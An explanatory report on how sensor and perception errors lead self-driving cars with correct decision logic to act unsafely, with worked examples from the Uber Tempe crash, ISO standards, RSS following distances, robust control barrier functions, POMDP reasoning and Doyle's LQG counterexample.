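# How faulty input data makes a correctly specified AI system cause harm: misperception in self-driving cars

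## How a self-driving car turns sensor data into action

A self-driving car measures its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder). Software turns the measurements into a list of objects, and the car applies its driving rules only to that list. If an object is missing or recorded incorrectly, the car can hit someone even when its rules are right for every real situation. For example, the rule "brake for pedestrians" won't make the car brake for a pedestrian whom the software has recorded as a signpost.

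An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driving. For more than two decades, engineers mostly built these systems as a chain of separate stages, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Many newer systems merge the stages into one large neural network, but an error's path from a sensor to the brakes is easiest to trace in the older design.

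### One pedestrian, stage by stage

Suppose a person steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. The person is 3 metres from the car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. These numbers are invented, but the hardware in this example is that of a real Uber test car, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described in unusual detail after the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

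A self-driving car starts with measurements from its sensors. Uber's car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a single lidar on the roof. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and timing its return, and radar does the same with radio waves. The lidar reached a little over 100 metres in every direction, while the radars reached 180 metres but only in a beam 20 degrees wide. Cameras supply the detail needed to read a traffic light, but they perform poorly in low light and in scenes that mix glare and deep shadow, and they measure depth poorly at long range (Molloy and McDermid, 2022, *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*). Manufacturers therefore combine data from several kinds of sensor, a step known as fusion. The car's software must still identify a pedestrian from the pixels and laser returns.

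Detection and classification turn those measurements into labelled objects. Detection finds that something is at a certain spot, and classification assigns it a type. Uber's software had four types: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for anything it could not identify. If all goes well, the output includes a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the car's path.

Tracking links detections over time. If the object is detected 14 centimetres nearer the car's path a tenth of a second later, and the software treats both detections as the same object, it can calculate the object's heading and its speed of 1.4 metres per second. If the software treats them as two different objects, each appears to be standing still. Perception covers all the steps so far, from raw data to a list of objects with types, positions and speeds.

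The prediction stage uses that list to forecast where each object will go next. Uber's system combined an object's past positions with a goal typical of its type. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, was normally assigned the goal of continuing along the lane. The forecast therefore depends partly on how the object is labelled. The pedestrian, walking at 1.4 metres per second, will enter the car's path after 2.1 seconds. When the car arrives at 2.9 seconds, the pedestrian will be a metre inside that path.

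The planner uses the objects, forecasts, map and route to output a path and a speed for the car. Here it detects a conflict and plans to brake. A steady deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, much gentler than an emergency stop, halts the car in about 32 metres. The control stage converts the plan into brake and steering commands, and if we ignore computing delays, the car stops 8 metres short of the pedestrian.

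If only the classification changes, to "signpost", the software gives the object a speed of zero and forecasts that it will stay 3 metres clear of the car's path indefinitely. The planner finds no conflict, so it holds 50 km/h. That is the right decision for a signpost, because a car that braked for every roadside post would make little progress.

Some cars on the road today don't separate these stages so clearly. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the entire chain from camera to steering and pedals, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules, with a single neural network. Such a system may have no rule about pedestrians to inspect, which makes it hard to say that its decision logic was correct. It still depends on sensor data as much as a system with separate stages does.

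Self-driving systems still use a list of objects, and that list can still omit a pedestrian. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these merged designs, points out that they keep their structure but train the parts together around the final driving behaviour. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, keeps an explicit list. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and explicit objects and road elements that the company uses for safety checks while the car drives. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the fusion component breaks the scene into dozens of objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic cones. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the familiar order: sensor data go into fusion, objects come out,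 and later parts of the network produce driving actions and predictions about other road users.

### Why the planner cannot check its own input

The system's world model is its current internal picture of the road. (Waymo (2026) also uses the term for software that generates artificial driving scenes for simulation.) Molloy and McDermid observe that the decision-making part of the system has to treat the world model as "ground truth", meaning how things really are, because it has no other source to compare the model with. A "correct" decision algorithm can therefore behave unsafely if the model is misleading enough, for example if it omits an object in the car's path.

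Every world model is wrong to some degree. It lags behind the road because signals take time to arrive and software takes time to process them, and its detail is limited by the resolution of the sensors. The international standards body ISO (2022) describes what a vehicle or a human driver perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". In this report, misperception means a difference between the world model and the real road that matters to the decision, so placing a pedestrian 5 centimetres too far to the left does not usually count.

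The planner has limited information for judging whether a label is wrong. The car has several sensors, but in the chain above their data is compared during fusion, before the planner receives anything. Classifiers usually attach a confidence to their labels, say 93% for "pedestrian", but that figure comes from the same software that may have made the mistake. Molloy and McDermid add that these figures often lack a sound statistical basis, and that learned classifiers tend to be overconfident about inputs that were rare in their training data. A planner can treat a label with caution when its confidence figure is low, but it can't take the same care with a wrong label that has a high one.

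Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, work through the consequences for a robot with an object in its path. Their table compares the true state of the world with the robot's world model for each possible action: carry on, slow down, go around, or stop and wait. When the object is there, going around it is the safe choice if the model includes it, but the table lists that action as "Not possible" if the model leaves it out, because the robot has nothing to go around. The robot can then only carry on into the object, hit it more slowly, or stop, which it would have no reason to do.

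### Missing objects and phantom objects

A perception system produces a false negative when it misses an object that is there, and a false positive when it reports one that is not. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a car about to enter a roundabout to show that either error can do harm. If the system misses a cyclist already on the roundabout, the car may pull out and kill the cyclist. If it reports a cyclist where there is none, the car stops without warning and the driver behind may run into it. Hawkins and colleagues rate the second outcome as less severe, which seems right, but the risk of causing it means that a designer cannot solve the problem of missed cyclists simply by making the software more likely to report them.

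Mistaking the pedestrian for a signpost in the earlier example is partly a missed object and partly a false detection, because the list omits a real pedestrian and includes a nonexistent signpost. Counting detections alone would not reveal the error, since perception did report an object there.

Molloy and McDermid therefore use a longer list of ten prompts for finding errors in a world model. Besides missing and extra objects, the list covers wrong labels, reversed directions (a pedestrian walking towards the car is shown walking away), objects that appear too late, and objects that come and go from one image to the next. They also stress that many errors are harmless. In one of their pictures, a Tesla's display shows a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which would probably vanish from the display as the car drove on. In another, a Tesla has mistaken the moon for an amber traffic light.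 This error could matter because the car might slow down for a light that no other driver can see. Whether an error is dangerous depends on the road situation and on how the rest of the system responds.

### Whether a human is also watching

The effect of a perception error also depends on whether a person is watching the road. The standard scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5, with the main division between Levels 2 and 3. A chart for the public in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that at Levels 0 to 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. At Levels 3 to 5, that person is not driving. A Level 3 feature can prompt the person to take over. Level 4 features don't do this, but they work only under limited conditions, as in a local driverless taxi. A Level 5 feature would work everywhere. SAE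 International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the scale, uses the term "automated driving system" (ADS) only for Level 3 and above, where the system performs the complete driving task, including avoiding crashes.

The levels depend on what the driver still has to do, not on how capable the software is. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle a whole city trip, but Nebot and Berrio Perez class it as "L2++" because the driver has to watch the road throughout.

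Whether a driver supervises the car matters a great deal when the software misperceives something. A supervising driver does not rely on the car's world model and can see a pedestrian whatever label the software has chosen, so the driver is an independent check, though not a very good one. Molloy and McDermid point out that perception software does better than people in some respects and worse in others, which makes it hard for drivers to predict when it will go wrong. A driverless car lacks this check unless its designers replace it with another. The Uber car in Tempe fit neither category neatly, because its ADS performed all the driving but an operator on board was responsible for catching its mistakes.

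When a driverless car cannot safely continue a trip, its own fallback is to try to reach a minimal risk condition, typically a stable stop. But ISO defines the fallback as a response to a failure, or to the *detection* of a design limit or potentially hazardous behaviour. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost detects no problem, so it does not start the fallback.

### Broken parts, and working parts that are not good enough

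Two international standards cover different ways a car's electronics can cause harm. The older one, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, current edition 2018), covers malfunctions, which are hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system does not behave as its designers intended. The cause may be a random hardware failure, such as a chip burning out, or a systematic one, such as a programming error present in every copy. The standard grades the necessary safety measures from A to D, with D the strictest.

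Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors fail. The shuttle limits itself to a low speed, at which its short-range sensors are sufficient, and takes its passengers somewhere safe. The system can detect the failure, and its designers have decided in advance how it should respond.

The newer standard, ISO 21448, is titled "Safety of the intended functionality" and covers systems that can cause harm even without such faults. In the standard, a design limit that can cause harm is called a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it are called a triggering condition. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The triggering condition here is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. A mechanic would find nothing to repair, and the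 car could brake at the same sign again even if every part were replaced with an identical new one.

This is also why the usual defences against broken parts work less well against misperception. A common defence is to compare two sensors. In an example from ISO 26262, a system treats a gap of 5 °C or more between two temperature sensors as a fault and switches to a safe state. The example includes a warning that if both sensors fail in the same way, the gap stays small and the fault goes unnoticed. Similarly, a classifier can assign the same wrong label to images from two healthy cameras.

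The line between the standards is less clear than their titles suggest. FAME's *Malfunctioning behaviour* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of terms for automated mobility, defines malfunction as failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". No designer intends a car to overlook a pedestrian, so on a plain reading every misperception would be a malfunction. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because their remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and is used to find departures from it, whereas ISO 21448 is used to check whether the intended function itself is safe. ISO 21448 also defines intended behaviour broadly enough to allow for the technology's inherent limits, so a camera that cannot see through fog counts as behaving as intended.

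ISO 21448 covers more than failures of perception. A functional insufficiency can be a performance limit, such as a sensor with too short a range, or a gap in the specification, the statement of what the system must do. For example, the specification might omit an uncommon road sign. People often disagree about which of the two was involved in a particular crash. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks on a car's electronics, which are covered by a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

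All of this can happen without the car reporting a fault. NTSB investigators found that the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip that ended in the death in Tempe.

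## Why decision logic that is correct for the true situation can fail on an estimated one

A self-driving car can follow a provably safe rule exactly and still do something dangerous, because the proof concerns the true state of the road and the car acts on an estimate of it. Let s stand for the true state: what is on the road, where it is and how fast it is moving. Let ŝ ("s-hat") stand for the state in the car's world model. A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A typical safety proof establishes the following:

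For every state s, the action π(s) is safe in s.

The car has only ŝ, so it carries out π(ŝ), which the proof guarantees would be safe if the road matched the world model. On the real road, that action is guaranteed to be safe only if ŝ equals s or is close enough to s that the same action is safe in both states.

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a controller that must keep a swimming pool between 30 and 40 °C. The controller provably does so if it reads the true temperature. But if the sensor can be wrong by up to 3 °C, it may read 29 °C when the water is at 32 °C. The rule permits any heating that brings the reading to 40 °C or less, so the controller can heat the water by 11 °C, to a true temperature of 43 °C. The controller followed its rule, but it chose how much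 to heat the water from a reading that was 3 °C too low.

### A following distance that is safe on paper

The same thing can happen with one of the best-known safety rules for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. The simplest one sets the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead in the same lane. It assumes a bad case: the lead vehicle brakes hard, while the car behind takes time to respond, speeds up in the meantime and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is

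d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | speed of the self-driving car | 20 m/s |
| w | speed of the lead vehicle | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the self-driving car | 0.5 s |
| a | its maximum acceleration during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | the minimum braking it applies afterwards | 4 m/s² |
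| B | the maximum braking of the lead vehicle | 8 m/s² |

The first three terms add up to the distance the self-driving car covers before it stops, and the last term is the lead vehicle's stopping distance. Comparing these two distances is enough because the lead vehicle brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the lead vehicle stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to prove that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

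With the values in the table, the self-driving car needs 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 = 68.2 metres to stop and the lead vehicle needs 25 metres, so the required gap is 43.2 metres.

Suppose the lead vehicle has broken down and stopped, but the world model estimates its speed at 20 m/s. A stationary vehicle has no stopping distance, so the last term should be zero and the required gap is 68.2 metres. A car following at 43.2 metres satisfies the rule as calculated from its world model but is 25 metres too close.

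Smaller errors in the speed estimate leave smaller shortfalls:

| True speed of the lead vehicle | Gap needed | Shortfall if the estimate is 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 43.2 m | none |
| 19 m/s | 45.6 m | 2.4 m |
| 15 m/s | 54.1 m | 10.9 m |
| 10 m/s | 61.9 m | 18.8 m |
| 0 m/s | 68.2 m | 25.0 m |

A car that is too close can still avoid a crash if it brakes hard and soon enough. Suppose the software corrects its estimate of the lead vehicle's speed to zero just as the gap reaches 43.2 metres. If the car then does the least that the rule permits, accelerating for half a second and braking at 4 m/s², it hits the stationary vehicle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. If it holds its speed for that half second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 35 metres, with 8 metres to spare. At 20 m/s the car covers those 8 metres in 0.4 seconds, so even with hard braking the correction can come only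 about 0.4 seconds later. A good tracker may well correct the estimate in time, since a rapidly closing gap contradicts the estimate that both vehicles are moving at the same speed. But trackers don't always do so, and wrong forecasts of another vehicle's motion have led to real collisions.

Treating every vehicle ahead as stationary would remove this particular danger. The formula does this if B is infinite, and the car would then always leave 68 metres at this speed, or 3.4 seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it "does not allow a normal flow of traffic", and want regulators to set reasonable values for the rule's parameters instead.

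Those parameters can be wrong too. The example assumes that the self-driving car can brake at 4 m/s². If a slippery road reduces that to 2 m/s², the required gap rises to 101 metres with everything else unchanged. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), an analysis of RSS, points out that a safe distance on an icy hill is very different from one on flat, dry pavement, and that probably nobody would want to use a car that always kept the worst-case distance. It proposes dividing road conditions into many small sets, each with its own proof. The car then has to work out which set it is in, and it could get that wrong.

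None of this is a mistake in the RSS proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that their account of the driving policy at first assumes a "utopic sensing state" that faithfully represents the world. They later list sensing mistakes, along with hardware and software failures, among the ways a car with a provably safe policy could still cause an accident. Their target is one such accident per billion hours of driving, which they hope to reach with redundant sensing.

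### How close the estimate has to be

Whether a sensing error leads to a wrong decision depends on its direction as well as its size. A single figure for sensor accuracy, such as 5%, therefore isn't enough to judge whether an estimate is safe to act on. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car is travelling at 30 m/s and a vehicle is standing still 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking now at 3 m/s² or more if the vehicle is in its lane and there is no time to change lanes, but it needn't brake hard if the vehicle is at the side of the road. The two positions might be only 5 metres apart, which is about 3% of the distance to the vehicle. A 5-metre error in the distance straight ahead would often matter much less.

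They therefore judge an estimate by the action it leads to. Let Q(s, a) be a score for how good action a is in the true state s. An estimate ŝ is acceptable if the score of the action chosen from it, Q(s, π(ŝ)), is at most a small amount ε below the score of the best action, Q(s, π(s)). The sensing system may fail this test with a small probability δ. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly treats even an egregious perception failure as low-risk if it does not affect the safety of the car's planned motion.

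A designer can also look for actions that are safe for every state the estimate might represent. In the pool example, a reading of 29 °C with an error of up to 3 °C means the water is between 26 and 32 °C. Raising the temperature by 4 to 8 degrees keeps it within limits in every case. This approach fails if the sensor can be wrong by more than 5 °C, because the possible temperatures then span more than the permitted 10 degrees and no single adjustment is safe for all of them.

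Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out a version of this for moving machines. They start with a function h that is zero or positive when the machine is in a safe state and negative when it isn't. For a car in traffic, h could be the actual gap minus the required gap. A common kind of safety filter permits only actions that satisfy

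rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that rises with h and is zero when h is zero. The closer the machine gets to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. An existing theorem guarantees that a machine which starts in the safe region and meets this condition will stay there, as long as the filter uses the true state.

If the filter has only an estimate, the guarantee needs a stricter condition. Suppose the error in the estimate is never larger than ε. Dean and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if its actions satisfy

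rate of change of h ≥ −α(h) + ε(c₁ + c₂ × size of the control input)

with both sides calculated from the estimate. The constants c₁ and c₂ reflect how sharply the terms of the condition can change between neighbouring states. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary condition again. When ε is too large, there may be no action that satisfies it, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

Both filters were tested on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its tilt within limits. Software trained on 800 labelled images estimated the tilt and position from camera pictures. From the same starting point, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe region, while the stricter one kept it inside. The ordinary filter failed even though the largest error in its data was slightly smaller, at 0.183 compared with 0.201.

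This kind of guarantee works for errors of degree, such as a tilt that is slightly off or a pedestrian whom the software places half a metre too far to the left, but not for a pedestrian who is missing from the world model, because there is no estimated position whose error could be bounded. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) makes this distinction by treating failed detections separately from disturbances in the state.

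### Why the most probable label is a poor basis for action

Perception software can give the planner a single best estimate or a probability for each possible state, as *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) explains. A planner that receives only the best estimate lacks information it may need.

Suppose the software gives an object ahead a 95% chance of being a signpost and a 5% chance of being a pedestrian about to step into the road. The most probable label is "signpost", and the right action for a signpost is to drive on. Suppose also that hitting a pedestrian counts as 1,000 units of harm, needless braking counts as 10, and braking always prevents the collision. These figures are invented, and a real collision would probably be worse relative to needless braking.

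- Driving on has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.
- Braking has an expected cost of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

The car should brake, even though the object is probably a signpost. To find the point at which braking becomes worthwhile, let p be the probability of a pedestrian. Braking is better when

(1 − p) × 10 < p × 1,000

which means p > 10/1,010, or about 1%. In general, if a collision costs C and needless braking costs N, the threshold is N/(N + C).

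Acting on the more probable of two labels amounts to using a threshold of 50%. According to the formula, that is right only if C equals N, meaning that hitting a pedestrian is no worse than braking for a signpost. A planner that receives only the top label behaves as if the two errors were equally bad, a weighting no sensible designer would choose deliberately.

With such a low threshold, about 99 of every 100 stops made when the probability is just above 1% will be needless. Braking is still worth it under these assumptions, because the 99 needless stops do 990 units of harm and the remaining one prevents 1,000. But passengers would hate stopping so often, and a needless stop does more than 10 units of harm if another car is close behind. If it does 100, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the car should drive on past the same object.

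The classifier can handle some of this, for example by outputting "pedestrian" whenever the probability of one exceeds 1%. But the right threshold depends on the car's speed, the traffic behind it and the other actions available, which the planner can take into account better than the classifier can.

### Decisions over beliefs

The standard mathematical framework for such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means the decision-maker gets only indirect evidence about the true state. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, apart from chance. The decision-maker keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, instead of a single estimate. Its policy assigns an action to each belief.

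The belief changes with every action and observation. For each possible new state s′,

new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation given s′) × Σ P(s′ given s and the action) × old belief in s

where the sum runs over all the old states s, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. The sum predicts how the world has moved on, and the factor in front of it adjusts the prediction to the new evidence.

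A POMDP can also consider actions taken to gain information. Suppose the car in the last example can also slow down slightly, at a cost of 1, and look again before deciding, with enough room left to brake. The second look raises an alarm 90% of the time if the object is a pedestrian and 5% of the time if it is a signpost. The car brakes if there is an alarm and otherwise drives on.

- A pedestrian with no alarm has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which contributes 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 to the expected cost.
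- A signpost with an alarm has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which contributes 0.0475 × 10 = 0.475.
- Easing off adds 1.

The total is about 6.5, lower than for braking at once (9.5) or driving on (50). But easing off isn't the best action in either true state. If the object is certainly a pedestrian, the car should brake, and if it is certainly a signpost, the car should drive on. A policy that is optimal for every true state would therefore never ease off, however good its input. Such a policy can fail on an estimate both because the estimate is sometimes wrong and because the best action under uncertainty may be one that the policy never takes.

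After an alarm, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.045/0.0925, or 49%. The most probable label is *still* "signpost".

Real streets are far too complicated for anyone to solve this exactly, so practical systems have to approximate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that describing each vehicle by six quantities, with only ten possible values for each, gives a million states per vehicle. Three vehicles give 10¹⁸ combinations, and a full belief needs a probability for every one. The researchers also doubt that the Markov assumption is adequate for driving, where road users react to each other.

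One approximation is to limit risk instead of minimising expected cost. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019) proposes a design that carries uncertainty from perception and prediction through to the planner, which keeps the probability of a collision below a set limit. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to RSS by limiting the probability that the car needs a larger gap than it keeps. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the lead vehicle is stationary and a 95% chance that it is moving at 20 m/s. The car then has to leave 68 metres with a risk limit of 1%, but only 43 metres with a limit of 10%. In the 2022 paper's simulations of merging onto a highway, safety could be traded against performance by changing the risk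 level.

A planner that uses probabilities can still fail, because the probabilities can be wrong too. If the real chance of a pedestrian is 5% but the software estimates 0.5%, a planner with a 1% threshold drives on. Such an error is realistic, since learned classifiers tend to be overconfident about unusual inputs, as Molloy and McDermid point out. Taking more images may also help less than the calculation suggests. Whatever made the software misread an object in one image is often still there in the next, so ten images may provide little more evidence than one. And if perception doesn't report an object at all, the planner may have no pedestrian to assign a probability to.

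*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an extension of RSS to uncertain perception. The extension uses the perception system's confidence as a lower bound on the probability that the car's actions are safe, which is useful only if that confidence is accurate. For example, if perception supplies a set of possible states that contains the true one 99.9% of the time, and the planner chooses an action that is safe in all of them, the action is safe at least 99.9% of the time.

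### When estimation and control can be designed apart

In some systems, engineers can safely design the estimator and the controller separately. Control theorists call this the separation principle. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) describes the classic case, in which the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, and the noise is Gaussian. Linear means that effects add up in proportion to their causes. Quadratic means that being twice as far off target is four times as bad. Gaussian means that random errors follow a bell curve.

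Under these conditions, the optimal control is u = Kx̂. The estimate x̂ comes from a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements. The multiplier K is the same one that would be optimal if the controller knew the true state x. One team can therefore calculate K as if perception were perfect while another builds the best possible filter, and the combination will have the lowest expected cost of any design.

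The reason is easiest to see with a single variable. Apart from a part that no controller can change, the expected cost depends on the average of R(u − Kx)², where R is the weight on control effort. Splitting the true state x into the estimate x̂ and the estimation error gives

average of R(u − Kx)² = average of R(u − Kx̂)² + RK²Σ

where Σ is the variance of the estimation error. There is no cross term because the error of the best estimate is uncorrelated with anything calculated from the same data. Setting u = Kx̂ reduces the first part on the right to zero. The second part doesn't matter for the choice of u, *provided* that the controller's actions have no effect on Σ.

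That proviso is harder to establish than it looks. Georgiou and Lindquist report that early authors often assumed it without proof, and that even a popular textbook stated a more general result than its proof supported. They prove the principle for a broad class of controllers and extend it to some kinds of non-Gaussian noise, including noise with sudden jumps, but only for linear systems with a quadratic cost.

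Driving doesn't meet these conditions. A car's actions affect what it can perceive, since slowing down before a blind corner gives the sensors more time and edging forward gives them a better view. The cost isn't quadratic either, because missing a pedestrian by a metre is much better than hitting one, but missing by 20 metres is no better than missing by 19. Perception errors also don't fit standard noise models. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) warns that the output of vision software can have "wildly biased, state-dependent errors".

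Relying on the principle anyway can make the following-distance rule fail. If there is a 95% chance that the lead vehicle is moving at 20 m/s and a 5% chance that it is stationary, its probability-weighted average speed is 19 m/s, though it is almost certainly not moving at that speed. In the linear-quadratic case, the controller would need only this average. Here, the average gives a gap of 45.6 metres, which is slightly more than the car needs if the vehicle is moving and 23 metres too little if it is stationary.

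Designing perception and control separately can still be a reasonable approximation. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) studies a controller that treats the output of learned perception as if it were true. For the linear controllers in that work, the resulting loss of performance is limited as long as the perception error stays within a known bound in the region where the system operates. This analysis might fit a car staying in its lane on a clearly marked road, but it is a poor fit for deciding whether an object is a pedestrian.

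### Doyle's result

Even where the separation principle holds, it guarantees the best average performance only if the designer's model is right. It doesn't guarantee that the system will tolerate a small error in the model. An optimal controller that knows the true state does tolerate such errors. In the standard single-input case, it stays stable if its commands have half or twice the intended effect. Engineers wondered whether the same controller kept some guaranteed margin for error when it worked from a Kalman filter's estimate.

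Doyle (1978) settled the question with a counterexample in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, whose entire abstract reads "There are none." LQG stands for linear-quadratic-Gaussian, the three conditions above.

The counterexample is a small system with two state variables, one control input and one noisy measurement. Let m be the real strength of the control input divided by its strength in the model, so that m = 1 means the model is exactly right. The designer also chooses a weight q for deviations from the target, and the random disturbances have an intensity σ. With

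f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

the system can be stable only if both of these are positive:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

1 + (1 − m)df

When q and σ both equal 1, f and d are about 4.24, and the system is unstable if m is below 0.88 or above 1.06. When q and σ both equal 60, f and d are 10, and the limits are 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator just over 1% stronger than the model assumes then makes the system unstable. Larger values of q and σ can make the stable range arbitrarily narrow. The controller and the estimator are both optimal in each case.

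In a single loop like this one, a sensor that reads 2% too high has the same effect on stability as an actuator that is 2% too strong. According to lecture notes for a course on feedback control (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2010), a controller might work very well when the system's gain is 1 but be unstable when it is 0.9 or 1.1.

Given this result, a company can't conclude that its self-driving car is robust just because its planner and perception system are both excellent. Even in a much simpler setting, two optimal parts can form a fragile system. The company also can't assume that a planner that tolerates errors when tested with perfect data will tolerate them when connected to real perception.

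Doyle's result shows that no guarantee covers all LQG designs. Many individual designs have comfortable margins, so the result doesn't show that self-driving cars are fragile. It also concerns stability, meaning whether small deviations die out or grow. The closest equivalents in a car are steering that weaves within a lane, or a following distance that swings back and forth. A car that drives smoothly into a pedestrian whom its software has labelled a signpost may be stable. Doyle advised designers to check the margins of each design, and said they could try to improve them by making the filter less than optimal. For a self-driving car, the equivalent check is to test the planner together with the perception system that will supply its input.

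## Sensor data that is degraded or tampered with

A self-driving car's sensor data can be wrong or incomplete before any software interprets it. Low sun can blind a camera, fog can block a laser pulse, and a parked van can hide a child from every sensor. People can also cause such errors on purpose, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. The amount of harm depends largely on whether the system detects that it has lost information.

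### How each sensor loses information

A camera pixel can record brightness only up to a maximum value, say 4,095. If glare brightens a pedestrian's coat to 4,500 and the sky behind it to 5,000, the camera records both as 4,095 and the pedestrian's outline disappears. A shorter exposure would restore the outline, but the shaded parts of the scene might then come out black. Even without glare, an object can fade into a background of about the same brightness, as a white truck can against a pale sky.

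Fog and dust scatter light, which reduces contrast. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which only 5% of the contrast is left. The loss is exponential, so at distance R in visibility V, the fraction of contrast that remains is about

e^(−3R/V)

Lidar has a harder time, because its light has to travel to the object and back. Fog cuts the returning light to about e^(−6R/V) of what it would be in clear air, where the return already weakens with the square of the distance. If a lidar can only just detect a pedestrian at 100 metres in clear air, its range in fog is the distance R at which

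e^(−6R/V) = (R/100)²

The table applies both formulas to the pedestrian from the first example, who was 40 metres ahead. The last column gives the highest speed from which a car could stop within the lidar's range, if it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Visibility | Contrast left at 40 m | Lidar range | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 100 m | 95 km/h |
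| 500 m | 79% | 67 m | 76 km/h |
| 200 m | 55% | 48 m | 64 km/h |
| 100 m | 30% | 35 m | 53 km/h |
| 50 m | 9% | 24 m | 43 km/h |

These figures are rough because they assume that fog weakens the laser about as much as it weakens visible light, and that the lidar always needs the same amount of returning light. Real fog also reflects some of the laser light straight back, which the lidar may record as an object that isn't there.

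Radar works much better in fog and dust because its waves are far longer than light waves, but it captures less detail. An ordinary car radar can't easily distinguish a truck standing across the road from a sign hanging over it. Radar also measures speed only along its line of sight, so a truck crossing at a right angle looks much like a stationary object. A car that braked for every stationary echo would brake for bridges and signs, so designers have often made the software ignore many of these echoes.

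Cameras, lidar and ordinary radar all have trouble with occlusion, where one object hides another. A pedestrian behind a parked van is missing from the data however good the sensors are.

### Why a silent loss is worse than a reported one

A list of detected objects doesn't record whether the camera could see the road. The list is empty when the camera has a clear view of an empty road, but it may also be empty when low sun has washed out the image and a stopped car is ahead. A planner that receives only the list can't distinguish the two situations.

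When a lidar pulse returns from a wall 60 metres away, that is good evidence that nothing solid stands between the car and the wall. A missing return is much weaker evidence of empty space, since the pulse may have gone into the open sky, hit a very dark surface or faded in fog. Some systems therefore keep a map that marks each patch of road as free, occupied or unknown. A system that treats unknown patches as free assumes they are empty without good evidence.

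The value of an empty list depends on how likely the sensors were to detect an object if one was there. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a stopped vehicle is ahead, and that the system would detect it 99% of the time in good light but only 20% of the time in heavy glare. If it reports nothing, the remaining chance of a stopped vehicle is

- in good light, 0.02 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98) = 0.02%
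- in heavy glare, 0.02 × 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98) = 1.6%

The second figure is about 80 times the first. With the invented numbers used earlier for the pedestrian and the signpost, braking became worthwhile at about 1%, so the car should brake in the glare and drive on in good light. A planner with no information about the glare will use the lower figure and drive on in both cases.

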